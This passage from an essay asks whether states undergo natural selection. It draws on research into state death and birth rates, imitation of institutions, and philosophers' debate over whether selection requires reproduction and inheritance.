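Two states can also copy each other, whereas no individual can be both the parent and the child of another. After Jena, Prussian reformers took the idea of a national army from France. France in turn adopted Prussian ideas about conscription and staff training after 1871, within a single lifetime of the Prussian reforms.

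States seldom create new states modeled on themselves, and when they do, the new state may resemble its parent closely in its courts but only weakly in its politics. Governments do, however, copy one another's armies, constitutions and ministries all the time. Selection therefore has a great deal of inheritance to work with if this copying counts as inheritance, but little if only descent from a parent state counts.

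### Whether a student counts as offspring

Rendall treats "having students" as the counterpart to having babies, where students are other actors that copy a trait. He thinks students matter more than babies in international politics. He also counts them towards a state's fitness, so other things being equal, a state that others are likely to imitate is fitter than one they are unlikely to imitate.

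The constructivist Wendt offers a different classification in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). Constructivists hold that shared ideas, more than material forces, determine how states behave and what they want. For Wendt, natural selection occurs when poorly adapted organisms fail to reproduce and better adapted ones replace them, which requires no thought. Cultural selection occurs when actors pass on the causes of their behaviour through imitation or social learning, and it depends on their ability to think. Wendt places learning outside natural selection because genes cannot transmit what an organism acquires during its life.

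Wendt uses the distinction to explain why states became self-interested. In a world without common institutions, states that happened to be aggressive would prosper at the expense of the others. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that there were 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, against about 200 today, and infers that many failed at power politics. The figures suggest elimination on a vast scale, but they don't show what the surviving units inherited. Showing that natural selection spread aggression would also require evidence that the successors of aggressive units were more aggressive than those of peaceful ones.

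Wendt suspects that imitation spread traits among states more than natural selection did, because it is faster. A state that sees a trusting neighbour fall can become ruthless within a few years, without any more states having to die. Imitation also depends on what people regard as success, and Wendt points out that this changes. Rulers once admired conquest, but today it tends to make a state a pariah. In his other mechanism, social learning, a state that others treat as an enemy comes to see itself as one, so the trait can arise from the relationship without being copied from a state that already had it.

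Wendt excludes learning because genes do not transmit acquired traits. States have no genes, and they can pass on what they acquire, as France did with conscription. Lewontin's principles also allowed for cultural inheritance. By the measure of resemblance used above, Chile's army would count as Prussia's offspring, because the slope is the same whether the later army belongs to a daughter state or an unrelated one.

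The better objection is that no state reproduced when Chile copied Prussia. This matters because a trait can spread by copying even while it reduces its bearers' fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* makes this point about "oblique" transmission, in which the young learn from adults other than their parents. Its example is the fall in Italian birth rates from about five children per woman to about two. Women with two children leave fewer descendants than women with five, so natural selection is a poor explanation for the change. The preference for small families must have spread in some other way.

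The same can happen among states. Suppose 10 of 100 states have a practice that doubles their risk of dying over some period from 10 to 20 per cent. Two of the 10 die, along with 9 of the other 90. If no state copies the practice, 8 of the 89 survivors have it, and its share falls from 10 per cent to 9. But if 9 of the 81 survivors without it adopt it, perhaps because the states that had it were rich or admired, then 17 of the 89 have it. Its share has risen to 19 per cent even though it makes states more likely to die.

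Copying would favour the same traits as natural selection if states reliably copied whatever helped others to survive. That depends on how well they can tell what worked, and they may also copy things that didn't help. Chile, for example, copied the Prussian army's helmets as well as its general staff. Emulation is therefore best kept separate from inheritance when asking whether states undergo natural selection, since a state that copies another comes to resemble it without descending from it.

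### If the practice is the unit

If the members of the population are practices rather than states, each adoption of conscription counts as a birth and each abolition as a death. A practice's parent is the version its adopters copied, and its fitness is its expected number of further adoptions. On this view, Chile's general staff does descend from Prussia's. Wendt himself treats the trait as the thing that changes.

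Tracing practices rather than whole states also makes the long lists of parents easier to understand. Meiji Japan took its navy largely from Britain, its army first from France and then from Germany, and much of its 1889 constitution from Prussia. The state as a whole has no obvious foreign parent, but its navy and army each have a fairly clear line of descent. Selection can also work faster on practices than on states, since an institution may spread to several countries in the time it takes one state to die.

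A practice can survive in other states after the first state to adopt it has dropped it or ceased to exist. Spain's liberal constitution of 1812, written in Cádiz during the war against Napoleon, lasted two years before the restored king annulled it, but it was a model for the constitutions of Norway in 1814, Portugal in 1822 and Mexico in 1824. The Local lists Norway's as the second oldest still in force. The Allies abolished Prussia in 1947, after defeating Germany, but Chilean cadets still parade in Prussian-style spiked helmets.

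Drafters may also copy a text without reproducing its effects. Rockmore and colleagues compare the wording of a constitution to an organism's genes, and its interpretation and practical effect to the organism's visible traits. Liberia was founded by American colonisers, and its 1847 constitution closely followed the American one. That constitution lasted until a coup in 1980, but a single party held power for the last century of that period. If survival or influence depends on how a government works in practice, selection would act on Liberia's one-party rule, which did not come from the American constitution.

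Treating practices as the unit also weakens the connection with Waltz, who wanted to explain why the surviving states behave prudently. The spread of a practice shows only that governments tend to adopt and keep it. They may do so because it wins wars, because lenders or allies insist on it, or because respectable states are expected to have it. Its success suggests that the states using it are better able to compete only in the first case.

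## How often states die and are born, and which ones

Waltz's argument about elimination works only if states themselves die, and if some kinds die more often than others. For decades scholars assumed that states' first aim was survival, but few counted the states that had not survived.

### How many have died

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of state death. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. A kingdom that becomes a protectorate has died by this definition, even if its king keeps his throne, but a coup does not count as state death. Fazal's later book, *State Death* (2007), starts from the fact that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

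That fact owes much to the unification of Germany and Italy. Of the 23 states on the Correlates of War list for 1816, ten no longer exist. Nine of them became part of Germany or Italy between 1860 and 1871, namely Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg, Saxony, two Hessian states, Tuscany, the Papal States and the Two Sicilies. The tenth was Austria-Hungary.

In *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), Jason Sharman, a political scientist who doubts that war selects among states, counts 206 states since 1815. Fifty fell to conquest, and about 15 of them never recovered. Anonymous study notes on *State Death in the International System*, posted on Knowt, instead list 50 deaths of all kinds among 202 states from 1816 to 2003. Some of those states merged or broke up, so fewer than 50 were conquered. The notes are a less reliable source, but the two counts imply a similar death rate.

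The difference between 50 and 15 matters more for selection. Between 1938 and 1941 Germany and its allies ended the independence of about ten European states, and nearly all regained it within a few years. A temporary death changes the mix of states only if the state comes back different. Ethiopia fell to Italy in 1936 and returned in 1941 under the same emperor, Haile Selassie. Korea was a monarchy when Japan annexed it in 1910 and came back in 1948 as two republics, so the conquest permanently ended the monarchy.

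### Deaths per state per year

The death rate of states is the number of deaths divided by the number of state-years, where a state-year is one state existing for one year. The Correlates of War list grew from 23 states in 1816 to about 40 in 1900, 65 in 1945 and 190 in 2003. That adds up to roughly 13,400 state-years, about 5,500 of them before the end of the Second World War.

The longer list that begins with some 219 states has 482 periods of independence up to 2016. About 195 were ongoing that year, so about 287 had ended. If the number of states fell evenly to about 60 by the First World War and then rose evenly to its present level, the list covers about 27,000 state-years. Because this total is an estimate, all the rates below are approximate.

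| States and period | Deaths | State-years | Deaths per 100 states per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War list, conquests, 1816–2003 | about 50 | 13,400 | 0.4 |
| The same, up to 1945 | about 48 | 5,500 | 0.9 |
| The same, permanent conquests only, 1816–2003 | about 15 | 13,400 | 0.1 |
| Longer list, endings of every kind, 1816–2016 | about 287 | 27,000 | 1.1 |

Firms die much faster than states. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new private businesses in the United States close within five years, or about 13 per cent a year. Established firms last longer, but even at the highest death rate in the table, 95 of every 100 states would still exist after five years. The economists whose reasoning resembles Waltz's were thinking of a population that turns over many times in a century. States on the longer list turned over perhaps twice in two centuries, and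 many of the later entrants were earlier states that had been restored.

State deaths also cluster in time, which the average doesn't show. Rendall compares the pattern to "punctuated equilibrium", a theory in biology of long stable periods between short bursts of change. Few states die for decades, and then many die around the Franco-Prussian War or a world war. The deaths in a wave are not independent. When Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg within about two months in 1940, the five deaths were closer to one test of which states were fit than to five. Fifty conquests are therefore weaker evidence about the traits that help states survive than fifty unrelated bankruptcies would be about firms.

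### Which states died

Selection requires deaths to depend on traits. Fazal tested whether they do with event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to find what shortens patients' lives. It follows each state year by year and estimates how much a given trait raises or lowers the risk of death. Small differences in yearly risk can have large effects over decades. If a trait doubled a yearly risk of 0.9 per cent, about 40 of 100 states with the trait would survive fifty years, against about 64 of 100 without it.

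Location had the clearest effect on whether a state survived. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Fazal attributes this to mistrust between the rivals. Both might prefer an independent neighbour to a war over it, but each fears that the other will seize it first and gain land, resources and a better position. Neither can make a believable promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it early.

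*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (Lemke, 2025) finds that buffer states also die more often in Lemke's larger set of states, which includes the unrecognised territorial contenders. They do so partly because they lose more of their wars. Lemke finds no support for the idea that territorial disputes explain both why a state is a buffer and why it dies.

Being a buffer is an odd trait for selection to act on, because it depends on a state's location rather than its institutions or policies. A successor state on the same land may well inherit the position, as Poland did when it reappeared between Germany and Russia in 1918. But if every buffer state disappeared, the survivors would border one another without having learned or inherited any better way of governing.

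Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Sharman reads her results as showing that neither weakness nor a lack of allies made death more likely. Lemke also finds that strength is unrelated to state death, and that states that win conflicts do not last longer. Part of the reason may be that strong states fight more often and attract stronger enemies. Rendall points out that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed. The Two Sicilies had more land and people than any other Italian state before unification, but it fell within months after Giuseppe Garibaldi landed with about a thousand volunteers in 1860.

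These results count against the popular idea that weak states die. They count less against Waltz, who predicted that competition would punish imprudent states, because a weak state can be prudent. Quantitative studies usually measure power by population, industrial output, energy use and military forces, none of which shows whether a government chose its enemies well. To test Waltz's prediction properly, researchers would have to judge the prudence of each state's policy without knowing whether the state survived, and nobody has done that for two hundred states over two centuries.

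Micro-states are Sharman's most vivid evidence. Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with about 12,000 people, has no army. It earned its income from phosphate until the deposits ran low, then from selling banking licences and passports and housing asylum seekers for Australia. St Kitts and Nevis, with roughly 50,000 people, has sold citizenship to investors since 1984. The Seychelles had a coup in 1977, a year after independence, and in 1981 mercenaries tried to overthrow the new government. They failed, but the Seychelles would have kept its UN seat even if they had succeeded.

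None of the three could hold off a determined invader, and two of them have earned money from things that only a recognised state can issue. They show that a state can survive today without military strength. They are less informative about earlier periods, because all three became independent after 1945, when conquest had become rare.

### Recognised and unrecognised states

Almost all these figures come from lists of recognised states. *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991), by the sociologist David Strang, also covers unrecognised polities. Its data run from 1415, when Portugal captured Ceuta in North Africa, to 1987. States in the Western diplomatic community almost never lost their sovereignty, while European empires or their offshoots absorbed 263 unrecognised polities.

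Adding those 263 polities makes state death several times as common, and most of the states that died lacked diplomatic recognition. Only about a tenth of the states of 1820 passed the Correlates of War Project's test for diplomatic recognition. A century later nearly every surviving state was recognised, because some had gained recognition and many of those without it had disappeared.

Strang argues that the balance of power cannot easily account for this, because how a polity was treated depended so much on its status. Recognised states regarded one another as members of a community and treated outsiders by different rules. Strang cites the English jurist W. E. Hall, who wrote that "states outside European civilisation must formally enter into the circle of law-governed countries". Sharman goes further, concluding that the international system selected for legitimacy rather than strength.

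Some comparisons support him. Liechtenstein disbanded its army of about 80 men in 1868 and has stayed independent since. The Asante kingdom, in what is now Ghana, defeated a British force in 1824 and fought Britain several more times before Britain annexed it in 1902. Strang also discusses Katanga, a mineral-rich province that broke away from the Congo in 1960. It had revenue, Belgian support and its own troops, but no government recognised it, and UN forces ended the secession in 1963.

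Other cases show that strength was one way to gain recognition. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, after which Italy acknowledged its independence and other European powers sent envoys. Western governments gave up their legal privileges in Japan only after it had built a modern state and army. If stronger polities were more likely to be recognised, comparing the survival of recognised and unrecognised polities will attribute some of the effect of strength to legitimacy. To absorb 263 polities, the Europeans also relied on steamships, quinine and, later, machine guns, as well as on withholding recognition.

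Recognition could also depend on European plans, since a government that meant to annex a kingdom had a motive to deny that it was a sovereign state. The legal historian Charles Alexandrowicz argued that European powers had implicitly recognised many Asian rulers by signing treaties with them. If he was right, some of the polities Strang classed as unrecognised should be counted as recognised.

Recognition by other states sometimes failed to protect a state. Britain and France recognised Hawaii's independence in 1843, and the United States annexed it in 1898. Hanover was a fully accepted European kingdom when Prussia annexed it in 1866. Ethiopia was a member of the League of Nations when Italy invaded in 1935.

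Sharman is right that legitimacy mattered, but goes too far in claiming that strength did not. It is also odd to call recognition a trait, since it consists of how other governments treat a state. A colony that became independent in 1960 gained recognition from the UN and did not have to descend from a recognised state to get it. Butcher and Griffiths record that many of the states that died, including Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, later returned, usually when colonial rule ended. They came back as recognised states, although most of the states that died had not been recognised.

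The colonial conquests may have selected for a more durable trait, the way a state is organised. Most of the eliminated states ruled through vassals, whereas their successors have ministries, fixed borders and a single legal system, which the colonisers usually introduced. Rule through vassals became much rarer as the states that practised it disappeared. But Siam, now Thailand, abandoned it without being conquered. From the 1890s, its kings replaced hereditary local rulers with salaried officials.

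### Conquest since 1945

After 1945, violent state death (by conquest or occupation) almost stopped. The exceptions usually cited are South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed for seven months in 1990–91. Two deaths in nearly 8,000 state-years works out to about 0.03 per cent a year, roughly a thirtieth of the earlier rate.

Fazal attributes the change to a norm against conquest, and warned in her book that violent state death could become common again if shifts in power or preferences eroded that norm. But in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke uses data on the developing world and finds that deaths fell after 1945 only among territorial contenders, not among recognised states. As Lemke points out, this is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on norms, because such norms are supposed to govern how recognised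 states deal with one another.

Lemke's definition of state death may account for part of the difference. He counts the dismantling of the Iraqi state in 2003 and cases where a rebel movement with its own territory replaces a government. In a review of Lemke's book, Kristian Gleditsch calls this unconventional and asks whether it should also count when a movement without territory overthrows a regime. Annexation has almost vanished on Fazal's definition, but on Lemke's, recognised governments in poorer countries are as likely to lose their states as before, though often to opponents at home. Gleditsch still finds the results closer to the "English school", which sees states as a society with shared rules, than to realism.

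Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026) shows that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small, targeted seizures of land have continued, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center. Losing a border district does not kill a state, so states can compete this way for decades without any of them dying.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in February 2022 it attempted something larger, invading Ukraine and sending an army towards Kyiv. Ukraine lost much territory but kept its government and its independence. *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, by Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, describes Russia's actions as frontal attacks on the norm of territorial integrity, and says that pressure on the norm has grown since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The norm has so far held in most places, and the count of state deaths by conquest has not risen. The conquest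 of Ukraine would have been one death among about 195 states, though it might have encouraged others.

### Where new states come from

The UN began in 1945 with 51 members, about a quarter of today's number. Seventeen joined in 1960, nearly all of them former colonies in Africa. The newest member, South Sudan, joined in 2011 after seceding from Sudan.

Rendall writes that state births have "vastly outstripped" deaths. That is true of recognised states but not of the longer list, where about 260 states began after 1820 and about 290 periods of independence ended.

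New states have also tended to be small. In *The Incredible Shrinking State*, Lake and O'Mahony (2004) found that the average size of states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876, then halved over the twentieth century. Their figures leave out colonies, and the fall would have been steeper if they had counted Britain's and France's colonies as part of those states. They tested economies of scale in government, openness to trade, differences in what citizens want, and regime type, but none explained the whole trend.

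The average size of states rose while Germany and Italy were uniting, then fell as the empires broke up. If war eliminated small states, the average should have kept rising. Cederman and colleagues conclude that the familiar argument that war leaves ever larger and more powerful survivors does not extend to the twentieth century.

Births would contribute to natural selection only if some trait caused a state to produce more daughter states and the daughters inherited that trait. Nationalism is the leading explanation for the births. Cederman and colleagues use Ernest Gellner's definition of nationalism as the doctrine that the borders of states and nations should coincide. Under this doctrine, minorities in a state that contains several nations have a reason to leave. *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, which combines maps of borders with maps of ethnic groups since the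 nineteenth century, finds that ethnic fragmentation inside a state reduces its size.

The more divided a state's population, the more daughter states it tends to have, and the less divided they tend to be. In Yugoslavia the largest group, the Serbs, made up a little over a third of the population. When Slovenia left in 1991, nearly nine-tenths of its people were Slovenes. Division therefore helps cause births, but the slope measuring how closely daughters resemble their parents on this trait would be low at best. The births would not make divided states more common.

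The British Empire left more daughter states than any other parent of modern times. It gained its colonies through sea power, trade and early industry. Most of its daughters inherited none of these, but they did inherit common law and, in many cases, parliaments on the British model. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits next to another gene that gives an advantage. Common law may have spread in a similar way, carried by ships and settlers regardless of its merits. The wave of new states after 1945 came from the French, Dutch, Belgian and Portuguese empires as well as the British one, which suggests that it was caused more by a change in the surroundings than by an advantage in any parent's institutions.

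The parent government also affects whether a region becomes a state. In *Age of Secession*, Griffiths studied independence movements from 1816 to 2011, concentrating on how central governments respond to them. A government can refuse independence, use force and ask other states not to recognise the breakaway region. The Soviet republics became independent in 1991, but Chechnya, a republic inside Russia with its own independence movement, did not, and Russia fought two wars to keep it. The number of daughter states therefore depends partly on what the parent state's leaders will allow.

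### Europe before the French Revolution

States were eliminated more often in earlier centuries, although scholars disagree about how often. Tilly first estimated that Europe had about five hundred polities around 1500, then revised this to two hundred. By the twentieth century there were about 25. Scott Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), replaced such estimates with maps of European states at five-year intervals from 1100 to 1790. He found that small states kept thriving well into the period when large ones were supposed to have taken over. The average size of states, on a logarithmic scale, fell, and larger states were more likely to die than smaller ones. He attributes this pattern more to fertile soil and growing towns than to war.

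Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, reanalysed the same maps for 1490 to 1790 and matched them with a list of 346 wars between states. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215 in three centuries, which they see as little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process. They argue, however, that a simple count gives a tiny county the same weight as France. Their alternative is

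concentration = Σ *s*²,

where *s* is each state's share of Europe's territory. It equals the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. If Europe consisted of ten equal states, the figure would be 0.1. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is like going from eleven equal states to about four.

War contributed much of that growth. Cederman and colleagues counted a gain as war-related only if the winner and loser had fought on opposite sides during or just before the transfer. By this strict rule, Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war, while the Habsburgs grew first by marriage and later by taking land from the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more by peaceful means than by war. States that had already gained land in war went on to gain more, but when they compared each state only with itself at other times, this effect was too small to distinguish from zero.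 The pattern may therefore come more from lasting differences between states like Prussia and Saxony than from each conquest making the next one easier.

Cederman and colleagues also found that war by itself was only weakly associated with state death, which matters more for the elimination argument. The great powers mostly grew by taking provinces from states that went on existing. Marriage and inheritance also removed states. Philip Gorski and Vivek Swaroop Sharma, whom they cite, find that the number of dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610, and attribute the decline to rules that left the whole realm to the eldest son.

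Between 800 and 1850, the average European state lasted less than a century, counting only states with at least one city. This figure comes from Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, which combines maps of territorial control with the populations of 2,206 cities. That lifespan implies a death rate of more than 1 per cent a year, close to the rate on the longer list after 1816.

Italy's unification shows how eliminating states could spread an institution. Piedmont-Sardinia adopted a constitution in 1848 and extended it to Tuscany, the Two Sicilies and most of the Papal States as it absorbed them. That constitution became Italy's in 1861. This is close to what the evolutionary argument describes, although one case cannot show that the constitution helped Piedmont to win, and French troops did much of the fighting in 1859.

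### Ancient empires and New Guinea villages

Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues built a computer model of this process in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided the farmland of Africa and Eurasia into squares about 100 kilometres across and treated each as an independent community in 1500 BC. Communities attacked their neighbours, and larger ones and those with more cooperative institutions, such as an effective bureaucracy, were more likely to win. Winners could impose their institutions on the losers, but these institutions were burdensome and easily lost. Military technology, especially the use of horses, spread from the edge of the steppe and made wars more destructive.

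With a few simple rules, the model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in where and when large states appeared on historical maps up to AD 1500. This shows that war could have produced the pattern, but doesn't prove that it did. The model also assumes that a conqueror's institutions often replace those of the people it conquers, which is the step hardest to find in the record since 1816.

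Direct evidence on group deaths comes from much smaller societies. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea before or soon after colonial rule. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of local groups disappeared in each 25-year generation. Before 1945, recognised states died at a rate of 0.9 per 100 per year. At that rate, about 20 per cent would have died in 25 years, which is within the New Guinea range. At the rate since 1945, fewer than 1 per cent would.

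The New Guinea groups seldom died by massacre. After a defeat, most people scattered and joined relatives or friends in other groups, and the winners or their allies eventually settled the empty land. The defeated group's customs then disappeared as an organised whole, even though most of its members survived. New groups formed when existing ones grew and split, so successful groups produced new ones that could carry on their customs.

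Soltis and colleagues used the death rates to estimate how fast a custom that helped its group could spread by this route alone. Even on favourable assumptions, replacing one common custom with another would take 500 to 1,000 years. They concluded that selection among groups could explain slow changes over millennia but not the rapid ones that historians often describe. Recognised states died at a comparable rate only before 1945, and few have produced new states that took over a defeated rival's land.

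## Whether survival without reproduction is enough for selection

Granite contains more feldspar than quartz, yet many beaches consist mostly of quartz. Weathering turns the feldspar into clay, which washes away, while the quartz grains last and end up on the shore. Quartz grains don't reproduce, so quartz becomes more common only because the feldspar disappears. The biologist Leigh Van Valen called this natural selection in the non-living world.

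Since 1816, conquest has removed many states, and few of the survivors have founded new states that resemble them. The only natural selection that states undergo may therefore be survival-only selection, in which the mix of types changes because some last longer than others. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether this counts as natural selection and how much it can achieve.

### Populations that only shrink

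Bourrat (2014), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses Van Valen's beach to argue that natural selection needs neither reproduction nor inheritance. He calls things that last or perish without multiplying "survivors", and he simulated 5,000 of them. The program gave each a fixed chance of surviving a round, picked at random between 0 and 0.99. Each round, it removed individuals according to those chances and added none.

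A short calculation gives the expected course. After *n* rounds,

number left = 5,000 × 0.99ⁿ ÷ (*n* + 1)

average chance of surviving a round = 0.99 × (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

| Rounds | Number left | Average chance of surviving a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2,475 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 411 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.98 |

The average chance of survival nearly doubles while more than 99 per cent of the population disappears. The average can approach 0.99, the highest chance any individual had at the start, but can never exceed it.

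Bourrat calls selection by survival alone "weak" selection, a term he takes from the philosopher Samir Okasha. He contrasts it with "paradigmatic" selection, which builds complex adaptations such as the human eye. Okasha thinks weak selection is uninteresting because it produces no such adaptations. Bourrat replies that the two kinds differ only in how likely they are to produce them. An eye needs many improvements, each building on the one before. If individuals with the first improvement multiply, the second can occur in any of their descendants. Without reproduction, the second has to occur in a surviving individual that already has the first, which takes great luck or an enormous population.

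Populations of states are small. Suppose that sound public finance takes three reforms in a fixed order: a land survey, then salaried tax collectors, then a central bank. Each state has a one-in-ten chance per century of achieving its next reform. If ten states neither copy one another nor found new states, the chance that a given state has all three reforms after three centuries is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 1 in 100. Suppose instead that whenever a state achieves a reform, its daughter states replace all the others by the end of the century. Every state then starts the next century with the reforms of the most advanced one. The chance that at least one of the ten achieves the next reform in a given century is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and the chance of all three within three centuries is about 28 per cent.

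Bourrat then added the parts of reproduction one at a time. First he let a single individual have offspring, which could not have any of their own. The population still died out, after about 700 rounds. When parents passed the ability to reproduce on to at most a fifth of their offspring, the population shrank at first and then recovered to its full size. But the individuals with the best survival chance never made up more than about 5 per cent of it, because the program picked each newborn's chance at random. The best type took over only when offspring inherited their parent's survival chance, and it did so well within 150 rounds. In two further models, random mutations could strengthen or weaken inheritance, which became almost perfect over roughly 100,000 rounds. Bourrat concludes that reproduction and inheritance are products of natural selection rather than conditions for it.

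The models support the claim that survival alone is enough for selection only if mutation can produce the first parent. After that, most of the selection comes from births, so the models are weak evidence that a population can undergo selection without them.

Today's states partly resemble Bourrat's single parent and its childless offspring. Britain left dozens of daughter states, most of which have had no daughters of their own, though a few have, as Pakistan had Bangladesh and Sudan had South Sudan. But states are in much less danger of extinction than Bourrat's survivors. At the rate of conquest since 1945, about 0.03 per cent a year, half of today's states would still exist after some 2,300 years. Without births, however, a state that found a better way of governing would remain a single state.

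### Births without parents

In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) argues that natural selection requires the production of new members, but that these need not have parents. He divides reproduction into multiplication and inheritance. Multiplication is any process that produces a new member of the relevant kind. For example, a cell's ribosomes produce new proteins, which are not the ribosomes' offspring. Inheritance makes a new member resemble its parent more than the rest of the population.

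Charbonneau argues that evolution needs only the effects that multiplication and inheritance have on the population as a whole. Multiplication replaces lost members and separates an older generation from a younger one, an effect he calls "generation". Inheritance carries whatever change selection made in one generation into the next, which he calls "memory". Quartz on a beach does not evolve by this standard, since nothing replaces the lost grains.

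His main illustration is a thought experiment about bacteria that cannot divide. A researcher makes a batch, adds a poison and records each type's share of the survivors in a spreadsheet. She then makes a new batch with the same shares and repeats the process. Suppose that half of the first batch is resistant, and that 80 per cent of resistant bacteria survive the poison against 20 per cent of the others. The resistant share rises to 80 per cent in the second batch, 94 in the third and over 98 in the fourth. The population has both generation and memory, although no bacterium has a parent.

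Charbonneau also gives examples from nature. Some fish release steroids into the water, and the steroid level left by one generation influences how many of the next become male or female. The information passes through the water, so no young fish gets it from a particular adult. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, make normal proteins misfold in the same way. A cell builds the normal proteins from its own genes, so the prions do not produce the material for new prions.

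Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, combines Bourrat's argument with Charbonneau's and rewrites Lewontin's three principles. Minimal selection requires memory and differences that affect fitness. Papale defines memory as a correlation between successive states of the population, which does not require generations, so the beach qualifies. Paradigmatic selection also requires "regeneration", the population's capacity to maintain or increase its numbers by any means. Minimal selection can explain why some types become more common, but explaining where a new adaptation came from generally also requires regeneration, because a population that only shrinks will probably die out before improvements accumulate.

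Papale's best case of regeneration without parents comes from the biologist Joan Roughgarden's model of holobionts. A holobiont is an animal or plant and all the microbes that live on and in it. In one version of the model, young hosts pick up microbes at random from a common pool. The microbes multiply inside them, and holobionts with more of the helpful ones have more offspring. The new hosts and microbes then go into separate pools, and the cycle starts again. Helpful microbes become more common, although each new holobiont draws on so many old ones that none of them is its parent.

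New states form in much the same way, since Rockmore and colleagues count about nine parents for a typical constitution. On Papale's account, selection among states could build up advantages even if no state had only one parent, as long as states that survived contributed more to the common pool than states that failed.

It is doubtful that the states that last longest contribute most to the pool of institutions from which new states draw. A holobiont (a host and its microbes) that dies early leaves few microbes for later holobionts to acquire, but people who draft constitutions can copy one that failed, as they did with Spain's constitution of 1812. When drafters copy constitutions for their fame rather than their survival, the population retains features of earlier states, but not the effects of selection among them.

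States can also succeed by growing. Frédéric Bouchard, another critic of the standard view, points to the quaking aspen, a tree that sends up new trunks from its own roots. One aspen can cover more than a hundred acres and live for thousands of years without producing a separate tree. Papale answers that the trunks do reproduce, since a thriving trunk gives rise to others like it, and that the aspen is therefore a population of trunks. The United States grew in this way from thirteen member states to fifty. California's first constitution, of 1849, borrowed heavily from those of Iowa and New York. So the growth of one state was also an increase in the number of its members, with new members copying old ones.

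### The case for parents

In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* (2025), the philosophers Mingjun Zhang and Xingyi Li reply to Charbonneau and Papale. They first narrow the question to whether selection can build complex adaptations without reproduction, since hardly anyone denies that things which never reproduce can undergo weak selection. To show that it can, they say, a critic needs a case in which complex adaptations arise even though no member of the population produces another or passes its traits to another.

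Zhang and Li argue that prions fail this test because prions have parents. They say Charbonneau treats making normal proteins as if it were making prions. A normal protein becomes a prion only when an existing prion folds it into the prion shape, so the existing prion is the parent. It contributes no material to the new prion, but ribosomes contribute no material to proteins either, and Charbonneau counts them as taking part in making proteins. Charbonneau also imagines prions that only disable the molecules that help proteins fold correctly. More proteins would then misfold, but Zhang and Li see no reason why those proteins would take the one shape that makes a prion.

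Zhang and Li reject holobionts for a different reason. They accept that Roughgarden's population renews itself without parents, but they deny that a holobiont of this kind is a proper unit of selection, because its parts do not share a common fate. If a mutation kills the host, most of its microbes can live on in the soil or in another host. The partners also change from one generation to the next, so a helpful combination of host and microbe genes soon breaks up.

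This objection has some force for states. France lost what is now Belgium in 1814, but Napoleon's civil code remained law there. An officer corps or a legal code can outlive the state that created it and be used by that state's enemies. If a unit of selection needs parts that survive or perish together, individual practices qualify more easily than whole states do.

Zhang and Li object that the laboratory bacteria do not descend from one another and that the researcher does all the work of preserving the results. The fish have ordinary parents, from whom they inherit the capacity to respond to steroids. Charbonneau also admits that a surplus of one sex in one generation leads to a surplus of the other in the next, which is the opposite of what the example needs. He suggests that one can easily imagine a fish in which the same sex would be in surplus both times. Zhang and Li reply that imagining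 a case does not make it plausible, and that anyone who wants to revise an established theory has to produce a real one.

Zhang and Li's last argument is that the new definitions are both too broad and too narrow. The definitions admit the laboratory bacteria. To show what the definitions exclude, Zhang and Li describe a population that is half black and half white, in which each black individual has three offspring and each white one has one. The next generation is 75 per cent black. This is plainly natural selection, but the two generations differ so much that memory, understood as similarity between them, is weak.

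The example is a stronger objection to Papale's wording than to Charbonneau's, because Charbonneau wrote that memory retains *change* in the distribution. Both could avoid the objection by weighting each parent by its number of offspring before comparing the old generation with the new one.

Zhang and Li discuss only biology and leave open whether complex adaptation in culture requires parents. Because states are cultural products, the defence of parents does not settle the question for states. It does show that the other side has little evidence from nature, where researchers have looked much harder than in culture.

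### More or less Darwinian

Whether survival without reproduction is enough for selection may not be a yes-or-no question. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers a case he calls "culling", in which one type dies faster than another because it is worse at fighting disease, and neither type reproduces. Requiring the survivors to have offspring before culling counts as selection is difficult in most species, because generations overlap and it is unclear whose offspring to wait for. Godfrey-Smith leaves culling out of his definition, which requires that inherited differences cause different rates of reproduction. He describes this as deciding where to draw a line through a grey area, and thinks it empty to ask for the smallest part of the process that still counts.

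His book of two years later, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, still places reproduction "at the center of Darwinism", but replaces the single line with a scale. Paradigm populations, at one end, can evolve complex adaptations. Marginal ones, at the other, meet the requirements only barely or in part. Five properties help to place a population on the scale, and Godfrey-Smith presents the list as incomplete:

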